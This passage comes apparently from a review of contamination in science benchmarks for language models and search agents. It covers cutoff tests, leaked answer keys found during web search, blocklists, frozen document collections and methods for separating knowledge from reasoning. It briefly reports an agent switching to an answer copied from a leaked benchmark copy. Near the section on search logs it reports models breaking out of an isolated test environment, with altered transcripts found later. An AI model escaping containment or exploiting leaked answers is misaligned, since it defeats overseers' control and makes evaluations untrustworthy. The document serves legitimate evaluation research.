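influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

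where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and *L* is the model's prediction error on the document. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest. *G* corrects for how sensitive the model is to changes in different weights, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Training on a document changes the weights so as to reduce *L*. A document gets a high score if that same change makes the answer more probable.

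The researchers needed a model with public training data, so they used OLMo 2 7B and picked 40 papers known to be in those data. For each paper, they wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one rewritten question, then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all 40. For the rewritten questions, it ranked first for 7 and in the top three for 10.

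This supports their explanation, but the sample is small and part of the contrast was expected. A fill-in-the-blank question is almost entirely the abstract's own words, so training on the abstract would make the missing word more probable. A low rank for a rewritten question also does not show that the paper had no influence.

### What a missing drop means

If accuracy does not fall at the cutoff, the source papers may still have been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that they do not equate a lack of decay with a lack of contamination. The model may have trained on the papers without being able to use them for questions in a different form. Or memory may have helped it on the older questions while the newer ones were easier, so that the two effects cancelled out. With enough comparable questions, a flat result does support the narrower conclusion that the model would probably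 score about as well on new papers of the same kind.

A lower score on papers published after the cutoff does not prove that a model remembered the older ones. The newer papers may be harder, or may cover subjects on which the model was trained on less background literature. Comparing two models with different cutoffs on the same questions can help separate these explanations. For example, model A might have a January cutoff and model B a July cutoff. B might lead by 3 points on papers from the previous year, which both models could have seen, and by 8 points on papers from the spring, which only B could have seen. Harder questions would lower both models' scores, so they do not readily explain B's larger lead on the spring papers.

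It is unclear how far the findings from mathematics apply to biology. A capable model can derive the answer to a mathematical question from the question itself, so it may gain little from remembering the paper. How much longer the cilia became without ORV5 cannot be derived this way, so memory could matter more for such questions, and accuracy could drop more at the cutoff.

### How many questions the test needs

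Many cutoff tests are too small to find a drop of realistic size. If *n* questions come from before the cutoff and *n* from after it, and accuracy is about *p* in both sets, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 200 questions in each set and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the sets is 9.8 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy were 5 points lower on new papers, the test would detect the drop only about 17% of the time.

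To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap *d*, a tester needs about

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

questions in each set. For a 5-point gap and accuracy near 50%, that is about 1,570, or 3,140 in all. Even a 10-point gap requires about 390 in each set. Even the whole of ChemBench would be too small for the 5-point test. If half of LitQA3's 168 items happened to fall on each side of a model's cutoff, the margin would be about 15 points.

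These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions from the same paper share its subject and terminology, so a model that does well on one is more likely to do well on the others. They therefore provide less information than the same number of questions from different papers.

### Cutoff tests in chemistry and biology

The questions in *ChemExplain* show a molecule or reaction and ask which structural feature best explains an observed effect. The paper compared GPT-4o's accuracy on two sets of 200 questions, matched by category, one from papers published before the model's cutoff of 1 October 2023 and the other from later papers. The model scored 68.5% on the older set and 68.0% on the newer one, a difference of one question. *ChemExplain* concludes that exposure to the source papers did not measurably raise accuracy.

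The 95% confidence interval in the cutoff test runs from −8.6 to 9.6 points, so the result is consistent with GPT-4o having gained 9 points from having seen the older papers. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, since the benchmark has about three questions per paper. Allowing for this widens the margin for GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark from about 2.7 to 3.1 points, and a similar adjustment would bring the margin in the cutoff test to between 10 and 11 points. A language model also rewrote the findings as questions, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this can hide a drop in scores.

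A study of genetic experiments did find a drop, but memory may not be the cause. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) collects results from CRISPR screens, which alter the activity of thousands of genes to see which ones affect, say, a cell's survival. A model is given a description of a screen and lists the 100 genes it predicts will matter most. It scores 0 for a list no better than random and 1 for a perfect one. Most of the screens came from a public database. To test for memory, the researchers added 19 from five publications that appeared between September 2025 and April 2026.

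| Method | Score on 334 test entries published after 2021 | Score on the 19 newest screens | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.157 | 0.111 | −29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.147 | 0.098 | −33% |
| Counting how often each gene mattered in older screens of the same type | 0.133 | 0.089 | −33% |
| Small neural network trained on older screens | 0.057 | 0.066 | +17% |

De Brouwer and colleagues point out that the language models' scores fell on the newest screens while the small neural network's did not. They consider this consistent with the idea that part of the language models' advantage on older screens comes from training on text about them. But the simple count's score also fell by a third, and the count uses only screens published before 2021, so it could not include the results of any screen in either group. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the count was almost the same on the older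 screens (0.024) as on the newest (0.022). Seventeen of the 19 newest screens measured molecular outputs, such as the activity of a signalling pathway, compared with about 12% of the older test entries. Most of the drop may therefore reflect a harder set of questions, but it is difficult to say more with only 19 screens from five publications.

De Brouwer and colleagues also looked at how Gemini 3 Pro's score varied with a screen's publication year, type and number of citations. The number of citations accounted for most of the apparent effect of publication year. This is consistent with memory, because a model has more chances to learn the results of a widely discussed screen. However, scientists may also cite screens of well-studied genes more often, and the effects of those genes are easier to infer.

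Siu and colleagues ran a larger test, using clinical trials rather than findings in papers. For a given disease and year, they asked models which proteins drug trials for that disease would target for the first time. They mixed the real targets with decoys, which were proteins already targeted in trials for related diseases. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen real target above a randomly chosen decoy, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 1,373 combinations of disease and year, the six models averaged 0.747 before their training cutoffs and 0.740 after. Siu and colleagues estimate that any true drop is at most 0.035, about a seventh of the models' advantage over guessing.

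They conclude that the models relied mostly on plausibility rather than memory of the trials. A simple count of each protein's past trials for related diseases supports this, since it scored 0.754 without a language model. Some uncertainty remains because a company may announce a trial long before it starts and most of the cutoffs are approximate. The models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning step by step. Larger models may memorize more of their training data.

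## Web search as a tested skill and as a leak

A training cutoff offers little protection once a model can search the web. If a journal publishes the ORV5 paper in June, a model with a January cutoff can find and read it the same day. It may also find a copy of the benchmark, with its answer key, that someone posted after the cutoff.

Search-time contamination affects agents, which are models that work in several steps. A search agent writes a query, reads the results, opens a page, and then decides whether to search again or answer. Neither clean training data nor questions written from new papers prevent this kind of leak.

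### The first measurement

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if one of the addresses was on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and contained the benchmark's name. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% in GPQA. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark, and switched to it.

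On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent was over 10 percentage points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another was 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. Since the leak affected only 3.4% of the exam, this drop would lower the overall score by about half a point.

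Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages had helped. Those pages may have included copies or discussions of the questions, or just useful new information. GPQA scores barely changed under any restriction, even with search switched off, which suggests that the agents could answer most of its questions without the web.

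The 3% is a rough figure because an address with the benchmark's name in it doesn't guarantee that the agent saw the answer, and the method misses copies on sites other than Hugging Face. The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Leaks in medical benchmarks

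Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at what the agents actually read. They distinguished three types of leak:

| Type of leak | What the agent finds | How Wang and colleagues detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address points to a benchmark or an exam site | A program compared addresses with a list of patterns, including dataset names and flashcard sites |
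| Question context | A page with the question's wording or the article behind it, but not the answer | A program measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question, relative to the question's length |
| Explicit answer | A page that shows the question together with its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checked for long verbatim passages of the question paired with the correct answer |

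Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the explicit answer leaks that the language model reported for MedQA. On part of another benchmark, Medbullets, all the model's reports were correct and it found 83% of the leaks, but the 83% is based on at most a dozen leaks.

Most of the experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that shows every query, page and reasoning step. Wang and colleagues ran it on 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, while MedXpertQA and Medbullets contain harder clinical questions. HLE-149 contains the 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam left after an audit removed faulty items.

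| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer leaks | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

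Nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions leaked, probably because exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks have been copying them for years. Newer benchmarks also leaked, but less. One of the URLs on Wang and colleagues' list is for a research article that reprints MedXpertQA questions.

Search also helped on a benchmark with few detected leaks, raising the MedXpertQA score by 12 points. The agent found the answer next to the question for fewer than 1% of the items, so detected leaks account for less than one of those points, even if the agent would otherwise have got all of those items wrong. The rest came from ordinary reading or from leaks that the detector missed.

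When the agent found a leaked answer, it usually used it. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time before an explicit answer leak and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

They also estimated how each type of leak changed the agent's chance of reaching the correct answer at a given step, using a Cox model, a method from medical survival studies:

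*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃)

Here *h*(*t*) is the chance of first reaching the correct answer at step *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is that chance when no leak has occurred. Each *x* changes from 0 to 1 when its type of leak first occurs, which multiplies the chance by exp(*β*). For explicit answer leaks, this factor ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on HLE-149, although the HLE-149 figure is based on three questions. For benchmark metadata, it was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, so merely seeing a suspicious address did not help and may have been a sign that the agent was struggling and searching more.

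### How much a leak adds to a score

The effect of leaks on the overall score depends on how many questions leak and on how many of those the agent would have got wrong anyway:

inflation = *s* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

where *s* is the share of questions that leak, *a*₁ is the agent's accuracy on them with the leak, and *a*₀ is what its accuracy on them would have been without it.

If *a*₀ is high, even a large leak has little effect on the score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. It scored 97% without search, so search could have added at most three points, and it scored 99% with search. The 97% may partly reflect memorization, since MedQA's questions have been public since 2020. On the same questions, another commercial agent, Step Deep Research, had a leak rate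 of 9% and gained one point from search.

Leaks probably raised scores more on MedMCQA. Tongyi DeepResearch answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly and about 85% of the others. If it would have answered 85% of the leaked questions correctly without the leaks, then the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score.

Wang and colleagues' headline figure is higher: they report that contamination inflates performance by up to 4% on HLE-149. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no search result had a suspicious address (20.8%). The same subtraction gives very different results for the other benchmarks:

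| Benchmark | Score on questions with no suspicious address | Score on questions with one or more | Overall score minus score with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-149 | 20.8% | 29.2% | +4.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 37.6% | 45.0% | +3.0 |
| Medbullets | 74.4% | 80.0% | +1.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.2% | 95.7% | +0.6 |
| MedQA | 92.8% | 88.0% | −1.5 |
| MedMCQA | 90.2% | 86.1% | −2.9 |

A difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions is a more likely explanation for these figures than contamination lowering the score on MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most leaks. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups are equally difficult, but an agent searches longer when a question is hard, so it has more chances to come across a suspicious address. Many of those addresses may also not be leaks, because the list of patterns includes common words such as "test" and "question", and a page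 about a blood test could match.

On HLE-149, the groups are also very small. The agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with a suspicious address and 16 of the 77 without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +22 points, so chance could explain it. Only three of the 149 questions show an explicit answer leak. The agent got all three right, so the detected leaks added at most 2.0 points, assuming it would otherwise have got all three wrong. The true effect is probably smaller.

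### When the source paper gives the answer away

Wang and colleagues also tested Valyu, a search agent that appears to rely on curated sources rather than the open web. It had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. They suspected this was because MedQA's questions circulate on exam sites, which Valyu does not search. They then tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose source papers it can search. They reported a leak rate of 78% in the main text but 65 of 100 in an appendix.

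These leaks did not require anyone to post the benchmark online. A PubMedQA question is an article's title, so an agent that searches PubMed for it will probably find that article near the top of the results, with the answer on the same page.

Whether this is contamination depends on the definition. Han and colleagues require the material to derive from the benchmark, as a copied answer key does. A PubMed abstract doesn't meet that condition, because the benchmark derives from the abstract. Wang and colleagues count any page that contains both the question and the answer.

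*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a more useful criterion, which counts access to information as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score by means other than the ability the test claims to measure. Under this criterion, opening the source article is a leak in PubMedQA but a success in the variant that tests retrieval, although it shows little skill when the query is the article's title.

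Wang and colleagues' question-context category includes finding the article a question was written from. Applied to LitQA3, that category would flag successful searches as contamination, so a leak rate means little unless the reader knows what the benchmark tests.

Some pages are harder to classify. Suppose an agent working on the ORV5 question learns from a later review that cells without ORV5 grow cilia twice the normal length. It has found the answer in the literature, but it hasn't shown that it can find the original paper or read its figures. LitQA3's writers tried to avoid this by choosing findings that appear in only one source, but a review published later can repeat a finding. A page that repeats the benchmark's own wording with the answer attached is a leak under either type of test.

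If a benchmark tests reasoning, its makers could let the agent search but filter each question's results to remove the source paper and every other text that reports the finding. The agent could still read about related genes.

### Separating finding from reading

A single open-book score combines several skills. An agent that gets the ORV5 question wrong may have failed to find the paper, overlooked the relevant figure, or misread it. Laurent and colleagues separated these steps in LABBench2 by asking the same questions about figures and tables in three ways:

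1. The model receives an image of the figure or table.
2. The model receives the whole paper as a PDF and must locate the figure or table in it.
3. The model receives only the question and must find the paper first.

There are 101 questions about figures and 100 about tables. The writers had to ensure that each could be answered only from that figure or table, not from the surrounding text. The leading models did well when they received the image, especially with tables. Their scores fell when they received the whole paper and fell again when they had to find the paper themselves.

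These scores can give a rough estimate of how often an agent finds the right paper. Let *p* be its accuracy when it receives the paper, *r* its accuracy when it has to find the paper, and *c* its accuracy when it fails to find it and has to rely on memory or guesswork. If it finds a share *f* of the papers, then

*r* = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *c*, so *f* = (*r* − *c*)/(*p* − *c*)

Suppose an agent scores 60% when given the paper and 36% when it has to search for it. If it would answer 10% of the questions correctly without the paper, it found about 52% of the papers; if it would answer none correctly, it found 60%. These estimates hold only if the papers it found were no easier to read than those it missed.

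If the agent scored higher when it had to search than when it was given the paper, that would be a warning sign. The agent might have found a clearer version of the figure, but it might also have found the benchmark's answers. Laurent and colleagues host LABBench2's tasks on Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues found copies of other benchmarks, so the second explanation would be worth checking.

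In LABBench2, web search and the ability to run code greatly improved results on LitQA3 and on questions about patents and clinical trials. They also helped with questions about supplementary files, but scores there stayed well below those for main texts. Laurent and colleagues suspect the cause is the variety of file types, which can include spreadsheets, PDFs and images. Questions about specialised biological databases remained among the hardest even with tools, and finding the right website is only a small part of answering them.

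### Searching for what the model already remembers

An agent can search the web and cite a paper but still answer from memory. For example, a model that has already read about ORV5 might search for "ORV5 longer cilia", find the paper and report that it confirms the result. A model that hadn't read about it would have to search for the gene to find out the result, but both would get full marks for retrieval.

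*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this behaviour with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, not specific to biology, about facts that are hard to find on the web. The questions are supposed to require searching, but the best model tested answered 44.5% of them correctly without tools in at least one of four attempts, from memory or by guessing.

The study then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The share of questions they answered correctly in at least one of four attempts averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with this tool. In a separate analysis of the search records, more than half of the queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document it had retrieved. Agents used supporting evidence within three steps of retrieving it less than a third of the time.

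*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search largely to confirm what they already believe. The search records support this, but the experiment with missing evidence is harder to interpret. Many of the remaining documents resembled the right ones and may have misled the models. A human researcher might also drop a correct hunch after a long search found no support for it.

To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers hired people to write 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

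GLM 5.1 also fell behind DeepSeek v3.2 on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%), though it led on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%). This suggests that memory had helped some models more than others. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which automatically generates questions from new facts, found a similar gap between scores with web tools (below 50%) and without them (below 11%).

Memory may matter less for obscure findings in biology papers. GPT-5.4's closed-book score on the rewritten LitQA2 questions was a quarter of its score with web search. Even if it had memorized every answer it got right closed-book, most of its correct answers with search would still have depended on what it found. A test can measure this directly by running every question with and without search and reporting separate results for those the model could not answer closed-book.

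### Blocking websites

The simplest control is a blocklist of sites that the agent may not open. Hugging Face is an obvious site to block, but Wang and colleagues also found medical questions on flashcard, exam-preparation, document-sharing and social media sites. Restricting access to the original dataset does not prevent these copies, because anyone with permission to download it can post it elsewhere. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with the canary string removed.

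Developers keep finding leaks that their blocklists missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes corrections made after the company improved its checks. In a multi-agent version of BrowseComp, the new checks found 11 answers that came from leaks. Anthropic extended the blocklist and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong without rerunning them would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. On Humanity's Last Exam, correcting three newly discovered cases reduced the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

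Running the affected questions again gives a better estimate of the model's ability, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. But this requires extra runs, and the model may find another copy of the answer. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test in which agents build their own tools for processing large datasets, used an extensive blocklist. Because the list might have been incomplete, it also used an AI judge to inspect the records of all 60 runs.

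Testers can also tell the model not to look for the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues do not accept this as a control, because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

### Freezing the document collection

Instead of blocking bad pages, a tester can give the agent a fixed collection of documents and no access to the web, as AstaBench does for its version of LitQA2. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *BrowseComp-Plus*, did it for BrowseComp in four steps:

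1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every part of the answer.
2. Student annotators checked the evidence and looked for more where it was incomplete, which took over 400 hours.
3. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler ones, and a search engine returned up to 100 pages for each, to serve as distractors.
4. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

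With the collection fixed, they could change the search tool while keeping everything else the same:

| Documents available | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| Fixed collection with a keyword search | 14.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed collection with a search by meaning | 35.4% | 70.1% |
| All the supporting documents, with no need to search | 93.5% | Not reported |

GPT-4.1 could answer nearly all the questions once it had the right documents, so its low scores were mainly due to search. Giving the same model a better search tool more than doubled its accuracy. Comparisons between commercial agents that each use their own search engine therefore mix the effect of the model with the effect of the search engine.

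A frozen collection has drawbacks. The team dropped more than a third of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because it could not collect complete evidence for them, and those questions may have been harder than the rest. The 100,000 documents are also much easier to search than the web. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, about ten points lower than with the better of the two tools on the fixed collection. Models can also still benefit from what they memorized in training. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 were trained on BrowseComp, because without any documents they scored much higher than other models.

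If a biology benchmark is meant to test retrieval, the searchable collection must include the source papers. The collection's makers should also check it for articles that reprint benchmark questions, because a collection of scientific papers may contain such articles even if it has no flashcard sites.

Repeated testing on the live web can create new leaks. Some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages, as the LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out in a discussion of Anthropic's BrowseComp tests. An agent's query may contain part of the question or a guess at the answer, and a later agent can find the resulting page. This cannot happen when agents search only a frozen collection.

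### Publishing the search logs

Search-time contamination depends on the model, the search tool and the day of the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark's makers cannot certify it as free of such leaks, and that whoever runs the test should report their checks for leaks alongside the score. The most useful evidence is the search log, which lists the agent's queries, the pages it opened and the steps that led to its answer.

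Wang and colleagues could study Tongyi DeepResearch in detail because it provides this information. For Gemini, they had only the final answer, summaries and a list of pages visited, so they could see that Gemini had opened a page containing the answer but not whether it had used that page. Checking logs need not be expensive, as their AI judge cost $221 for a study of 6,803 questions, or about three cents a question.

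Public logs can contain a benchmark's questions and answers. Han and colleagues warn that sharing them can spread the benchmark beyond its original source, although they published their own logs so that others could check the results. A tester could instead publish page addresses and a verdict for each question, and give the full logs only to auditors.

Logs are also only as reliable as the system that records them. Angulo and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which models broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators later found altered transcripts. No similar case is known in a biology benchmark, but testers who rely on isolation should record network traffic from outside the agent's environment.

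## Separating reasoning from knowledge

When a model answers without searching, there is no log of where the answer came from. Researchers have therefore tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. In these studies, knowledge means facts that a model can state from memory, such as a formula or the function of a gene, and reasoning means combining such facts, usually in several steps, to reach a conclusion.

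One objection is that expert reasoning consists partly of knowing which facts apply. A cilia specialist who hears about the ORV5 knockout may think at once of the related gene whose protein takes cilia apart, and then need only one short step of reasoning. In a similar theory from medicine, doctors diagnose by matching a patient to remembered "illness scripts". A student may have to work out what an experienced doctor recognises, so the same question can test reasoning in one person and recall in another.

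The objection shows that choosing the relevant fact could count as either knowledge or reasoning. Researchers can still test whether a model knows a fact and whether it can draw the right conclusion when given that fact. For contamination, there is also still a difference between a model that learned the answer itself during training and one that learned only facts from which it could infer the answer.

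### Sorting questions by type

The simplest approach is to label existing questions. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 11 benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. It trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on questions from MedXpertQA that experts had already labelled as knowledge or reasoning. A question about which element causes a certain livestock poisoning counts as knowledge, while a question about how to treat a mechanic with sudden breathlessness and contracted pupils counts as reasoning. The classifier labelled 32.8% of all questions as reasoning.

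Thapa and colleagues checked the sorting in several ways:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Classifier and MedXpertQA labels, 100 held-out questions | 81% |
| Medical expert and MedXpertQA labels, same questions | 79% |
| Classifier and medical expert, same questions | 81% |
| Classifier and medical expert, 100 questions from other benchmarks | 85% |
| Prediction from word count alone and MedXpertQA labels | 72% |

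The classifier matched the labels about as well as a doctor did. But a program that only counted words came close, so the classifier may partly be detecting long questions. If 15–19% of the classifier's labels are wrong, the true share of reasoning questions could be anywhere from about 14% to about 52%, depending on which kind of error is more common.

All five general-purpose models the team tested did worse on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 68.9% on reasoning and 77.0% on knowledge, while GPT-4o scored 58.5% and 73.0%. Weak reasoning could explain these gaps, but so could the number of facts a model needs for a long case description.

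A question's label also doesn't show how a particular model reached its answer. Thapa and colleagues found questions from MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam in one public training set for medical reasoning, and questions from PubMedQA in another. A model trained on those sets could answer a "reasoning" question from memory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* that sorting questions this way does not separate the tested model's knowledge from its reasoning.

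### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues instead gave models the facts they needed and measured how much their scores rose. Their method, KRUX, works as follows:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 extracts general facts from that text, leaving out the answer and any details specific to the question.
3. The researchers put these facts in front of the question and give both to a weaker model.

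If the weaker model improves, it had lacked the facts or failed to recall them. If it still fails, its reasoning is probably at fault. The weaker models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a version of each on worked solutions to mathematics and science problems to improve its reasoning.

| Model | GPQA | Selected LAB-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 32.4% |
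| Qwen with facts | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Reasoning-trained Qwen | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| Reasoning-trained Qwen with facts | 54.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama with facts | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Reasoning-trained Llama | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Reasoning-trained Llama with facts | 54.7% | 48.7% |

The facts raised the original models' scores by 9 to 15 percentage points. With them, the original models beat every reasoning-trained version without them. Li and colleagues put that lead at 10% or more, a relative figure that amounts to 4 to 6 percentage points over the best reasoning-trained version. They conclude that retrieving the right knowledge is a major bottleneck. Reasoning still mattered, because when both versions had the same facts, the reasoning-trained one scored 2 to 11 percentage points higher.

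The main weakness is that the list of facts also reveals which facts are relevant. DeepSeek-R1 chose them while solving the problem, and that choice is part of the reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may have narrowed the search even for a model that had already learned them.

They tested this with versions of Qwen and Llama trained only on mathematics. The original models did better when given facts from these versions' reasoning than when given facts from their own. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Llama's score rose from 47.7% to 53.9%. Yet when asked about the facts directly, the original models answered roughly as accurately as the mathematics-trained versions. The training apparently made the models better at bringing up relevant facts they had already learned, which is the skill the objection describes.

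The supplied facts might also have leaked answers. The researchers reviewed the facts from 100 solutions by hand and found no leaks. They also gave each original model the facts from its own solutions and saw no significant change in its score. The second check is weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1's facts, because hints from a model's own solution give it no new information. A better control would mix DeepSeek-R1's facts with an equal number of true but irrelevant ones, so that the model still had to pick out the relevant facts.

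KRUX draws on SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions that Li and colleagues took from ten benchmarks. From it they picked 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong when set to think briefly but right when set to think at length. The model's knowledge was the same both times, so they treated these questions as tests of reasoning. GPT-5's advantage from thinking longer grew from 3 points on the full collection to 12 on this subset. However, longer thinking also gives a model more chances to recall a fact, and some multiple-choice answers will have changed from wrong to right by luck.

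### Keeping the logic and changing the field

Another design compares two questions that require the same steps but different facts. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 such pairs from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. One pair has a physics question about the pressure of a gas and a chemistry question about the acidity of a solution. Both require the model to recall a formula, insert the given values and calculate. A model that solves only the gas problem can evidently follow the steps, so it probably lacks the chemical knowledge needed for the other.

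Most of the original questions came from existing benchmarks, including GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partners, and three models judged whether each pair matched. The researchers then made five comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one, two of which used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning version answered correctly and the standard version did not.

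Reasoning modes helped models with at least one question in 69 pairs, and with only one in 63 of these (91%). Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning should have helped with both questions, so the modes must mainly have helped models retrieve facts.

Chance could also explain why most gains affected only one question in a pair. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. These look like random changes, which would rarely affect both questions in a pair. If the 75 gains across the five comparisons had fallen on questions at random, about 97% of the pairs with a gain would have had only one. The observed 91% is therefore not evidence that the gains came from knowledge. A gain on only one question can also reflect better reasoning if the standard model had already solved the easier question.

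Some pairs also don't match. In one published example, the physics question gives the diameters of a pipe, which the model must square to compare the areas, while its chemistry partner gives the areas directly. In another, the partner's answer key has the same value as the original's, 0.6247, but the correct answer for the partner's numbers is about 0.88. Technical failures add to the uncertainty, since about 23% of model calls in the study returned no usable answer, mostly because the model ran out of space.

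Matched pairs are still a sound idea. To use them well, researchers would need to have specialists solve and compare the pairs, and to run each model several times to tell lasting improvements from luck.

### Revealing a paper in stages

Lew, Cao and Buehler (2026), in *ProjectionBench*, tested how much a model needs to know about a study before it can predict the findings. They took 45 articles on materials from March 2026 and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each main finding in one sentence, without web access. Each model did this with three amounts of information:

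1. The topic and the research question.
2. The same, plus the null hypothesis, which states that the treatment makes no difference.
3. All of that, plus the experimental procedure.

GPT-5 split the real and predicted findings into separate claims, such as "treatment increases stiffness", and judged whether they agreed. The final score, F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of the scored agreement and contradiction that is agreement, with recall (*R*), the share of the relevant claims that the prediction got right:

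F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A score of 1 is perfect. The averages were:

| Model | Topic and question | With null hypothesis | With procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The scores don't support the clear division Lew and colleagues draw between innovation, which they infer from success with little information, and reasoning, which they infer from success with full details. Almost all the improvement came with the null hypothesis, which GPT-5 wrote by negating the paper's own hypothesis. A null hypothesis that a potash treatment does not change the stiffness of a fibre composite reveals what the researchers varied and measured. The model then only has to guess the direction of the effect, because the score depends on direction rather than size. Adding the procedure,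 which should help a model that reasons from experimental details, barely improved the scores.

Some of the 45 articles have no experiment to predict, including a narrative review of low-protein foods and a review of nanomaterials for Alzheimer's disease. The automatic search filed a medical study of mechanical ventilation under "mechanical materials". GPT-5 extracted the findings, wrote the null hypotheses and judged the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage, and it may have favoured models from its own family. The benchmark also needs a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the new treatment works.

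### Predicting an experiment's outcome

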